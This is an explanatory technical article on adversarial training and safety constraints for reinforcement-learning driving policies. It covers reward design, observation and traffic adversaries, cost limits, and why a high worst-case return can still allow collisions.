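# Adversarial training and safety constraints for self-driving policies

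## Driving policies, adversaries and safety constraints

A self-driving car must repeatedly decide how hard to accelerate or brake and whether to change lanes. Engineers can write rules for these decisions or train a program to make them. In reinforcement learning, the program drives in a simulator thousands of times, receives a numerical score after each decision, and adjusts itself so that later drives score higher. The result is a driving policy, a learned function that turns what the car observes into an action.

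Self-driving policies can drive faultlessly in ordinary simulated traffic and still crash when their inputs are slightly wrong. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by training the policy against an adversary, a program that disturbs the car's sensor readings, the vehicle itself or the surrounding traffic. Safety constraints instead put explicit limits on the policy, such as a cap on the average number of collisions or a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. Researchers use the two methods both separately and together, and most of the evidence about either comes from simulation.

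Several of the experiments use Eclipse SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that staff of the German Aerospace Center started in 2001. It simulates each vehicle individually, using models of how drivers follow one another, change lanes and behave at intersections. An outside program can also take control of a vehicle.

### A drive as a series of decisions

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained policies in SUMO to make an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic with no signal to stop it. Their set-up is simple enough to serve as a running example. Each drive lasts at most 30 time steps, and the policy makes one decision per step.

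The state is the whole traffic situation at a given step. No set of sensors captures all of it, so the policy works from an observation. Here the observation contains the car's own speed and heading, and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of six directions (front, rear and the four diagonals). *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of observation, consisting of 26 numbers, in a follow-up experiment on the same manoeuvre. The policy uses the observation to compute an action, which is a single acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared. The simulator then moves all the vehicles, and the next step begins.

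After each action the policy receives a reward. Fan and colleagues define it as

r = v / v_max − c

where v is the car's current speed, v_max is 15 metres per second, and c is 1 if the car collides at that step and 0 if it does not. A car that travels at 12 metres per second without hitting anything therefore earns 0.8 per step.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive. Most methods weight later rewards a little less, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Fan and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward at the thirtieth step counts for about three quarters of the same reward at the first. The rewards for thirty steps at 12 metres per second add up to 24 without the discount and about 20.8 with it. Traffic varies at random from one drive to the next, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the drives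 that could occur.

This reward combines speed and safety in one number, so a fast drive that ends in a crash can score higher than a slower one without a crash. Suppose two cars each drive for 20 steps, ignoring the discount. The first travels at 15 metres per second and crashes on the last step, for a return of 20 − 1 = 19. The second travels at 13.5 metres per second and hits nothing, for a return of 18.

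For this reason, researchers often keep a second score, the collision cost, which counts only safety violations. In the running example, it is the sum of c over the drive, which is 1 for the first drive and 0 for the second. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) went further in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, leaving collisions out of the reward entirely. They trained a policy to take three simulated vehicles through an intersection, with a reward for getting vehicles through and a penalty for time. A collision appears only in a separate risk signal, as a value of 50.

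### The adversary and its limits

At each step, the adversary in Fan and colleagues' experiments adds a small disturbance δ to the true observation o, and the policy acts on o + δ. This changes the numbers describing the other cars without moving the cars themselves. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines its adversary the same way and compares it to sensor noise or to errors in the software that interprets the sensors.

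An adversary with unlimited power would teach a policy nothing, since no policy can drive on entirely false observations. The adversary is therefore usually limited to changing each number in the observation by at most ε, the perturbation size. Fan and colleagues test values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The physical size of these changes depends on how the observation is scaled. If a distance entered the policy as a fraction of 200 metres, a shift of 0.05 would be ten metres, a large error at an intersection. Wei and colleagues also limit the adversary to acting on five steps in a drive of at most 30, arguing that real dangers cluster in a few critical moments.

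Other adversaries act on the world instead of the policy's observations. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early and influential formulation, the next state depends on the actions of both the driving policy and the adversary, so the adversary can push the vehicle off course.

The adversary also needs a goal. In a zero-sum game, its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. With the reward above, a zero-sum adversary earns c − v / v_max at each step, so it gains 1 by causing a crash but 1.5 by tricking the car into driving at half its top speed for three steps. Fan and colleagues object to zero-sum training because the adversary may focus on making the ride slow or uncomfortable, which gives the policy little practice against the disturbances that cause collisions.

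Their alternative is a general-sum game, in which each player has its own reward and the two rewards need not sum to zero. The policy is still rewarded for a mixture of speed and safety, while the adversary's reward is only c, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The players' goals can also partly overlap. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, because a purely hostile adversary almost always does best by disturbing the car as hard as the limits allow.

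Zero-sum games do have a mathematical advantage. If the adversary has minimized the policy's return, no other allowed adversary can push it lower, so the designer has a lower bound on the policy's performance. An adversary that only seeks collisions provides no such bound on the return. For a car, though, a bound on a score that combines speed and crashes may not be the most useful guarantee.

### Two different problems

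We write π for a policy, ν for an adversary, R for the expected return and C for the expected collision cost. C is the sum of c over a drive, usually discounted, averaged over drives. Zero-sum adversarial training and constrained training try to solve the following problems.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | maximise over π: [ minimum over ν of R(π, ν) ] | Find the policy that keeps the highest expected return when an adversary, within its limits, pushes that return as low as possible. |
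| Limited collision cost | maximise over π: R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d | Among the policies whose expected collision cost is at most d, find the one with the highest expected return. |

Wen and colleagues call these the maximin criterion and the constrained criterion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) formulates the maximin criterion as a game in which the policy chooses actions to raise the discounted sum of rewards and the adversary chooses actions to lower it.

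The worst-case problem accounts for collisions only through the reward and sets no limit on them, whereas the constrained problem limits them through the threshold d. If a drive ends at the first collision and there is no discount, C is the probability that a drive ends in a collision, so setting d to 0.01 permits one such drive in a hundred. But the constrained problem contains no adversary, so even a policy that solves it perfectly in undisturbed traffic may be unable to cope with a faulty sensor. Liu and colleagues combine the two problems by requiring the expected cost to stay below the threshold under every allowed adversary.

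Solving the worst-case problem exactly is infeasible for a realistic car. The inner minimum is over every adversary within the limits, so training instead uses the worst adversary that a learning procedure finds. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. That result does not directly apply to driving, because accelerations and distances vary continuously, and even where an equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to reach it. A general-sum adversary changes the problem itself, since it raises collision cost regardless of the effect on the return.

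### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on safe driving policies use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Sometimes it means that the policy had no collisions in tests, or that the average collision cost stays under a threshold. In its strongest sense, it means that a safety rule holds at every step if certain assumptions are true.

A policy that never crashes in testing can still crash often when conditions change. Fan and colleagues ran 200 test drives per policy, and policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had no collisions in clean conditions. With an adversary limited to ε = 0.01, the same policies crashed in 59% of drives on average, and at ε = 0.05 in 99%. Wei and colleagues, who ran 500 test drives for each training run, saw PPO's collision rate rise from 0% to 82% at ε = 0.03, although their adversary could strike only five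 times per drive. Even if conditions do not change, zero collisions in 200 independent drives is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate as high as about 1.5% per drive, which would be far too high on a public road.

Collision rates also depend on the simulator's settings. According to Eclipse SUMO's *Safety* page, the program by default registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same stretch of road drops below 2.5 metres, whether or not they touch. It checks for overlapping vehicles inside an intersection only if the experimenter switches that check on. To cause crashes by overriding a vehicle's speed, an outside program must also turn off SUMO's built-in safety checks. Collision rates from two SUMO studies can therefore be compared safely only if these settings match.

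A bound on average cost is more informative than a test record because it sets in advance how much harm is acceptable, but it limits only the average over many drives. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can "guarantee safety constraints during the learning process", yet they also class it as approximately safe, for reasons their intersection task illustrates. A collision in that task carries a risk of 50 and the limit on expected risk is 5, so, ignoring discounting, a policy that collides in one drive out of ten satisfies the limit. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), accordingly places limits on expected cost in its lowest safety level, "constraint satisfaction encouraged", alongside methods that merely add a penalty to the score.

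The bound is meaningful only if training met the limit, the estimate of the average is accurate, and later drives resemble the ones used to estimate it. The last requirement is easy to break. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated robot car to run fast between two boundaries under a cost limit. Its average cost per run was 0.16 in clean conditions and 184 when an adversary with ε = 0.05 chose observations to raise the cost.

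*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version of the bound, which requires the total cost of a drive, rather than the average over drives, to stay under the threshold with probability 1. If a collision has a cost of 1, there is no discount and the threshold is below 1, this rules out collisions. Another option is to limit the probability that a drive ever becomes unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitably designed limit on expected cost implies such a probability limit, and does so exactly when there is no discount. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that rarely gets into danger but stays there for many steps can meet the probability limit and still exceed the cost limit.

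A constraint that must hold at every step is stronger still. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates such constraints with extremely safety-critical applications, where they must hold even while the policy is still learning. For a self-driving car, the rule might be that it never takes an action that brings it closer to the vehicle ahead than the minimum safe distance, which is the gap it needs to stop without a collision. A single violation breaks this rule, even if the car keeps a safe distance on average. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most research on safe reinforcement learning instead treats safety as a soft constraint, meaning that the training objective takes safety into account but the policy can still choose any action.

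A hard safety rule requires a model of how the car responds to its brakes and a bound on what other drivers will do, and every situation the car enters must allow at least one action that satisfies the rule. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers hard constraints the right choice where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving, but warns that they need accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. More generally, Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. A distance rule applies to the measured distance, so if an adversary or a dirty sensor has shifted that measurement, the car can obey the rule at every step and still be too close.

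## How a driving policy is trained against an adversary

Ordinary training teaches a policy little about rare dangers, because they hardly change its average score. In the left-turn example, a drive at 12 metres per second has a discounted return of about 20.8. Suppose one drive in a thousand contains an oncoming car that behaves unusually, and the policy always crashes into it. At worst, each crash loses the drive's whole return and incurs the penalty of 1, so the crashes lower the expected return by at most about 0.02. Driving 0.1 metres per second faster in every drive raises the expected return by about 0.17, eight times as much. Training will therefore favour the extra speed and may never correct the crash.

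A heavier penalty gives each failure more weight in the average but does not supply more examples. About two out of three batches of 400 drives do not include the unusual car at all, so the policy can learn nothing about it from them. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer note in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that averaging can hide failures even when each carries a large penalty, and that their rarity makes them hard to learn from. One remedy is to simulate many drives and train only on the worst few per cent, but that discards most of the simulation. An adversary produces bad drives on purpose, so every batch contains some.

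### The alternating loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the standard training procedure in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They treat any difference between a simulator and the real world as an extra force on the machine. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. They reason that a policy that can cope with the most disruptive forces an adversary finds should also cope with the simulator's errors.

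The policy and the adversary are both neural networks, and they take turns to learn:

1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of drives in which both act at every step, record the states, the policy's actions and its rewards, and use them to update the policy. Do this several times.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Run new drives, record the adversary's actions and its rewards, and use them to update the adversary. Do this several times too.
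4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither network changes much.

In the notation introduced earlier, round k of the loop computes

πₖ ≈ the policy π that maximises R(π, νₖ₋₁)

νₖ ≈ the adversary ν that minimises R(πₖ, ν)

Holding one side fixed turns each half of the round into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. While the adversary does not change, its disturbances are part of how the simulated world behaves, so any standard algorithm can train the policy there. The signs are only approximate because each side gets a limited number of updates before the other takes its turn. Ma and colleagues used five updates per side and 4,000 rounds, starting from a policy that had already had 5,000 rounds of ordinary training.

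The adversary has to keep learning because a policy that trains against a fixed opponent can overfit to that opponent's habits. Exact methods are impractical because, according to Pinto and colleagues, the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Training the policy and the adversary in turns avoids that growth, although *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the game's equilibrium as typically difficult to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026) still starts from the same two-player game.

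In the 2017 experiments, Pinto and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart and to move four simulated robots, with no driving tasks. During training, an adversary pushed on chosen points such as the feet. When they then changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their score than ordinary ones. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 7–8% higher than the best ordinary policy on two of the robots, about 1% lower on the other two, and the same on the pole.

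The adversary also found disturbances that a designer might not think of. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The policy then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, since the cart could have slowed down.

### Disturbing the vehicle

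The closest equivalent in driving is an adversary that interferes with the controls. If a is the policy's action, b the adversary's, and f the simulator's rule for moving the car, the objective is

maximise over π: [ minimum over ν of E Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + bₜ) and |bₜ| ≤ b_max

E is the average over drives, and Σ is the sum over the steps of a drive. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a simulated car has ten seconds to settle into a randomly chosen lane of a straight three-lane road. The policy sets the acceleration, up to 3 metres per second squared in either direction, and the steering, up to 20 degrees. The adversary can alter each by up to 20% of its maximum, which is 0.6 metres per second squared for acceleration and 4 degrees for steering.

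They compared this zero-sum version with one that gives the adversary the cooperative term described earlier. At each step, the adversary earns −r plus 3 points for each of the two disturbances it keeps below the maximum. Early in training, almost any push upsets the car, so a gentle push does as much damage as a hard one and also earns the bonus. As the policy improves, gentle pushes stop working and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do any damage, so the difficulty rises with the policy's skill.

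The disturbances resemble a fault the researchers observed on a real test vehicle, whose steering followed commands less exactly than their simulator assumed. They report that adversarial training made the policies more efficient and less prone to collisions than ordinary training did. But there was no other traffic on the road, so a "collision" means that the car left the road, and the experiment did not test whether the policies could avoid other vehicles. They also used simulation to test transfer to the real vehicle, with a more accurate model of the car.

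### Disturbing the observations

When the adversary attacks the observations instead, the objective becomes

maximise over π: [ minimum over ν of E Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], where the policy chooses aₜ from oₜ + δₜ and |δₜ| ≤ ε

This adversary can be a trained network or a direct search for the most damaging δ for a given observation. The exact effect of δ on the return is hard to compute because it depends on everything the simulator does afterwards, so the search usually maximises a substitute, L(δ). A common choice for L is how much the policy's action changes.

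The usual search follows a gradient. The policy is a neural network with known parameters, so calculus gives the rate at which L changes with each number in the observation. The search moves every number a small distance in the direction that increases L, cuts back any total change larger than ε, and repeats:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, ε )

Here ∇L is the list of those rates, α is the step size, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range from −ε to ε with the nearer endpoint. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or projected gradient ascent when it maximises, as it does here.

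Suppose a policy's acceleration rises by 20 metres per second squared for each unit of the scaled gap to an oncoming car, and falls by 10 for each unit of that car's scaled speed. With ε = 0.03, the attack that adds the most acceleration raises the reported gap by 0.03 and lowers the reported speed by 0.03. The policy then accelerates by an extra 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 metres per second squared into a gap that is smaller than it appears. In a real network these rates vary with the input, so the search takes many small steps. It can also stop at a disturbance that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall, so failing to find a dangerous disturbance does not prove that the policy is safe.

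He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a search that needs no gradient. Their policy drives on a simulated motorway in SUMO and chooses between staying in its lane, moving left and moving right, while SUMO's own driver model controls the speed. The policy observes 16 numbers, including the speeds of the six nearest vehicles and the distances to them. The attack replaces the observation o with

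õ = m · o + δ, where 0.8 ≤ m ≤ 1.2 and |δ| ≤ 0.05

The factor m alone can make a gap of 50 metres look like anything between 40 and 60.

The policy's output is a probability for each of the three manoeuvres, and the attack tries to change those probabilities as much as possible. He and colleagues measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. If a policy stays in its lane with probability 0.9 on the true observation but only 0.1 on the disturbed one, and otherwise moves left, D is about 0.53. The attack chooses m and δ to maximise

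c = D( π(o), π(õ) ) + D( π(o′), π(õ′) )

where o′ is the observation one step later. The method is Bayesian optimisation. It tries a disturbance, records c, fits a statistical model that predicts c for untried disturbances along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and next tries the one for which prediction plus uncertainty is highest. It needs only the policy's outputs, so it also works on a policy whose internal parameters are unknown.

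The policy then solves

maximise over π: E Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), subject to E[c] ≤ 0.0001 under the worst disturbance found

This policy-consistency constraint is so tight that a probability of 90% can move by only about half a percentage point. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it during training. The multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy meets it.

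The training loop therefore differs from the one in 2017. In each round, the policy drives on true observations, the search finds the worst disturbance for a sample of the recorded situations, and the update trains the policy to respond in nearly the same way to the true and disturbed versions. The policy never has to deal with the consequences of acting on a disturbed observation during training. The method assumes that a good decision on the true observation remains good if the policy makes the same decision on the disturbed one.

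In tests, the attack did alter what the policy observed as it drove. In traffic as dense as in training, c averaged 0.00007 for the new method and 0.0012 for SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the attack changed the new policy's choices far less. Training limits c itself, and the tests used the same kind of attack, so the result shows that the constraint worked but is little evidence of how the policy would handle other kinds of sensor error. The new method's return was only slightly higher than SAC's, at 134 against 129, with standard deviations of 13 and 20. The policies still collided in all but the lightest traffic.

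He and colleagues also trained the policy without the constraint, and the policy failed to learn at all. They suggest that the constraint may help the policy explore, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the gain in return could come from better exploration rather than robustness to false readings.

### Hostile traffic

Sensors and controls can work perfectly and a car can still crash because another driver cuts in or brakes hard. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a training method whose adversary steers another vehicle. If ψ stands for the adversary's parameters and P_ψ for the traffic it produces, the objective is

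maximise over π: [ minimum over ψ of E Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) in traffic P_ψ ], with ψ restricted to plausible traffic

For each drive, the MetaDrive simulator replays a nine-second recording of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The adversary takes over one of the recorded vehicles and gives it a new path. These paths come from DenseTNT, an existing neural network that predicts where vehicles will go next, so the adversary begins as a model of ordinary human driving.

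To update the adversary, ADV-0 holds the driving policy fixed and repeats four steps:

1. The generator proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. A quick calculation estimates the policy's return against each path. It lays the path over up to five of the policy's recent drives through the same scene and checks for overlaps, departures from the road and lost progress.
3. The method pairs up the paths. In each pair, the path that leaves the policy with the lower return counts as the better attack. Pairs with nearly equal returns or nearly identical paths are dropped.
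4. An update makes the generator more likely to produce the better attack in each pair.

This way of learning from ranked pairs comes from language model training, where it is called direct preference optimisation. Here the calculation, not a human, does the ranking. The ranking is repeated as the policy improves, because a path that once caused a crash may no longer do so.

The policy then takes its turn against the updated generator. For each drive, the generator again proposes 32 paths, and the method picks one at random, with probabilities that favour low estimated returns:

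probability of path Y ∝ exp( −Ĵ(Y) / τ )

Ĵ(Y) is the policy's estimated return against path Y, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A path whose estimated return is lower by τ is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. At a temperature near zero, the policy would always face the path with the lowest estimated return, and at a very high temperature the choice would be almost random. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best results. The policy drives against the chosen path and can learn from the outcome with any standard algorithm.

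The estimate in step 2 avoids simulating every candidate, but it does not account for how the policy would react to the new path. When the researchers fully simulated 12,800 candidates, the estimate matched the simulation on which of two paths was more damaging 80% of the time.

Two things keep the traffic plausible. The generator starts out as a model of human driving, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that starting point. It is trained to

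maximise over G: E[ −J(π, Y) ] − τ · KL(G, G_ref)

where G is the generator, J(π, Y) is the policy's return against path Y, G_ref is a frozen copy of the original generator, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The exact solution is

G*(Y) ∝ G_ref(Y) · exp( −J(π, Y) / τ )

A path to which the original model gives zero probability, G_ref(Y) = 0, stays at zero however much damage it would do, but an unlikely path can become common if it does enough damage. ADV-0's chosen attacks are somewhat less natural than random samples of traffic, scoring 11.4 against 9.8 on a penalty for unrealistic movement. A theorem about safety on real roads also relies on the attacks staying close to recorded traffic, and its assumptions affect what a cost limit can guarantee.

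ADV-0's adversary minimises the policy's whole return. Fan and colleagues reject this choice because it may reward the adversary for merely slowing the car down. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues against targeting only collisions, because the policy then never learns about other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at an intersection. Its measurements partly support both sides. Attacks chosen only for collisions caused crashes in 57% of drives and other failures in 8%, while attacks chosen by estimated return caused crashes in 51% and other failures in 21%. Differences in the reward may explain some of the disagreement. ADV-0 deducts 10 points for a collision and ends the drive, so the return already depends heavily on crashes, whereas Fan and colleagues' reward deducts 1.

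The main experiment trained policies on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 others. Traffic in the tests followed either the original recording or one of four kinds of attack, including ADV-0's own. The figures below are percentages of test drives that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT is an earlier method that selects the paths most likely to cause a collision and never updates its generator.

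| Traffic during training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes under ADV-0's attacks | Average over all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 without generator updates | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

Training with ADV-0 cut crashes by a quarter compared with training on recordings alone. It also helped in recorded traffic with no adversary, so the policies learned more than how to survive one kind of attack. The hand-written attacks were less useful for training, even though they caused crashes in 70% of drives against an ordinary policy, compared with 41% for ADV-0's attacks.

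The evidence for updating the generator during training is weaker. The updates lowered the average crash rate by 1.8 percentage points, which is less than the typical spread between training runs. More than half of that reduction comes from one algorithm, TD3, whose crash rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. The crash rate for another, GRPO, fell only from 23.7% to 23.5%.

A further test used 500 recorded scenes with real dangers, such as very short times to collision or hard braking. No adversary had altered these scenes, so they better test whether the training carries over to dangers that arise naturally. When surrounding vehicles reacted to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of drives, against 90% for policies trained only on recordings. The share of time in which only braking harder than 6 metres per second squared would have prevented a collision fell from 70% to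 34%. These results cover near misses and safety margins, not crashes, and the drives were still simulated. Even the best policies in the main experiment crashed in about one in six drives through recorded traffic. The simulator may have caused some of those crashes, because a replayed vehicle keeps to its recorded path even if the car in front of it brakes.

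## Why the best worst-case score can still allow collisions

Even the policy with the highest possible worst-case return could crash, because the return also rewards speed, and that reward can outweigh the penalty for a collision. In practice, adversarial training also relies on the worst adversary that a search found, which may not be the most dangerous one. It prepares the policy only for the kinds and sizes of disturbance that the designer allowed.

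### When a crash pays

The reward in the left-turn example is v/15, minus 1 for a collision. Here, rewards are not discounted, and each drive lasts up to 30 steps but ends if the car crashes. We can compare two policies in this setting, each facing the adversary that lowers its return the most.

| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Crashes | 20% of drives, at step 25 | none |
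| Return without a crash | 30 × 13/15 = 26 | 30 × 10/15 = 20 |
| Return with a crash | 25 × 13/15 − 1 = 20.7 | – |
| Worst-case return | 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 20.7 = 24.9 | 20 |

The fast policy has the better worst-case return, so perfect training would select it. Even if it crashed in every drive, its return would still be higher, at 20.7 against 20 for the other policy. A crash at step 25 lowers its return by only 5.3 points, which is the penalty of 1 plus the 4.3 points it would have earned in the last five steps.

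The same reward misdirects a zero-sum adversary, as Fan and colleagues warn. Because the adversary minimizes the car's return, it will hold the car at a standstill for the whole drive, for a return of 0, rather than make it crash at step 25, for a return of 20.7. A crash gives a lower return than a standstill only on the first step, where the return is −0.13. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) still defines its adversary as one that lowers the return.

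Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this kind of mistake in published reward functions. They compared the return from driving well until a crash halfway to the destination with the return from staying parked. Of the nine functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher one. For each function, they then calculated how often a car could crash before its average return fell to that of the parked car. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still match the parked car. One of the nine functions comes from a paper about a racing game, and the estimate for the teenager is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a lot of error.

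The reward in the 2025 left-turn example also fails the first of these tests. A car that drives at 13 metres per second and crashes at step 15 earns 12, while a parked car earns 0. However, Fan and colleagues do not rely on that reward alone, since their adversary's only objective is to cause collisions and they add separate limits in training.

### How heavy would the penalty have to be?

The natural reply is that the penalty of 1 is absurdly small and that a large enough penalty would solve the problem. In principle it would. If a collision costs K points and the fast policy crashes at step 25 in a share p of its drives, its worst-case return is 26 − p(K + 4.3). This falls below the slow policy's 20 when

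K > 6/p − 4.3

A penalty K of 26 is enough for a crash rate of 20%, but the penalty must be about 600 for a rate of 1% and about 6,000 for 0.1%. A penalty above about 22 also shifts the adversary from causing a standstill to causing the crash at step 25, because the crash then lowers the return more.

The argument holds beyond these two policies. No policy can earn more than 30 points from speed, so a policy that crashes with probability above p under some allowed adversary has a worst-case return below 30 − pK. Suppose another policy never crashes and always earns at least 20 points, whichever allowed adversary it faces. Then with K = 10/p, the policy with the best worst-case return crashes with probability at most p under any allowed adversary. This guarantee requires that such a crash-free policy exists and that training finds both the best policy and its worst adversary.

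*ROSARL* (2023) proves a related result for reinforcement learning without an adversary. It derives the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes an optimal policy minimize the probability of reaching them, and gives a procedure for estimating that penalty during training, which removes some of the guesswork in choosing it. But the lowest possible probability of a collision may still be above zero, and if the task allows the car to stay parked, a policy may achieve that minimum by never driving.

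Large penalties make learning slower and less reliable. With a penalty of 6,000 and a crash rate of 0.1%, nearly every drive earns 26 points and one in a thousand loses almost 6,000. The standard deviation of the return is about 190, so estimating the average return with a standard error of 1 takes around 36,000 drives, compared with the 3,000 drives in each of Fan and colleagues' training runs.

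Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) made this objection in general form in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. If returns without an accident lie between −1 and 1, holding the accident probability to p requires a penalty r much larger than 1/p. The variance of the return then grows roughly as pr², which is larger than r. For an accident probability of one in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed a billion, and a learner would need a billion drives on average to see one accident. They conclude that safety should not depend on the learned part of the system, and assign it to a planner with fixed rules. An adversary eases the shortage of accidents early in training, when it can still cause them easily. But as the policy approaches the target accident rate, crashes become rare even under attack, and the shortage returns.

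A heavy penalty can also stop a policy from learning to drive. For driving to score higher than standing still, the fast policy has to crash in fewer than about 4% of drives with K = 600, or about 0.4% with K = 6,000. An untrained policy crashes far more often than that, so it may learn to stay put and never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this danger but don't think it justifies lenient penalties. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the policy improves.

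Somebody still has to choose that value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the two main automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, don't help because neither defines safety in a form that a reward function could use. In practice, researchers tune the weights until the driving looks right. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so by trial and error.

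*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) applies such tuning. It gives policies a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and varies the collision penalty from 1 to 5 and the penalty for each action from 0 to 0.05. The resulting policies trade safety against efficiency to different degrees. Even a collision penalty of 5 is mild because, ignoring discounting and the action penalty, trying to cross still scores higher on average than waiting forever whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

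Liu and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as a Lagrange multiplier that the designer sets by hand. They argue that it may work for simple problems but becomes hard to balance or interpret when the reward already combines several aims. A separate limit on collision cost lets the designer state how much harm is acceptable, rather than how to weigh crashes against speed.

### Attacks that raise the return

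A policy that respects such a limit in undisturbed driving can still be dangerous under attack, and the attack need not lower its return. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if its expected return is higher than that of the best policy within the cost limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit has a higher expected return than the best one. Suppose the fast and slow policies above were the only two available, with the returns and crash rates given there, and the limit allowed crashes in 1% of drives. The slow policy would then be the best policy within the limit, and the fast policy would be tempting.

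The best permitted policy also tends to use up its whole crash allowance. If a policy can choose its speed at random at the start of each drive, it can drive fast in 5% of drives and slowly in the rest, which brings it exactly to the 1% crash limit and raises its average score from 20 to 20.2 points. Liu and colleagues prove that the best permitted policy reaches the limit whenever tempting policies exist and such mixing is possible. Any disturbance that adds danger then pushes the policy over the limit.

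They built two attacks on this reasoning. Both shift the observation o to a false one, õ, within the perturbation size ε:

maximum-reward attack: choose õ to maximise Q_r(s, π(õ))

maximum-cost attack: choose õ to maximise Q_c(s, π(õ))

Here s is the true situation and π(õ) is the action that the policy takes after seeing the false observation. Q_r and Q_c are learned estimates of the total reward and total cost that will follow that action. If the maximum-reward attack raises the return above that of the best permitted policy, the policy under attack has become tempting, so it must be breaking the limit. On the road, such an attack would be a false reading that makes the car drive faster than it safely can. It is also hard to notice, because an operator may investigate a car that arrives late, but an early arrival looks like good performance.

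Liu and colleagues tried the attacks on three simulated robots: the car described earlier, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost at each step in which it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond a permitted zone and incurs a cost at each step outside the zone. The tasks include no road traffic, so the cost does not count collisions with other vehicles. The policies had been trained with a cost limit of 5 and no adversary. The table gives their average cost per run, with a dash where there was no test.

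| Task | No attack | Minimise reward | Change the action most | Maximise cost | Maximise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
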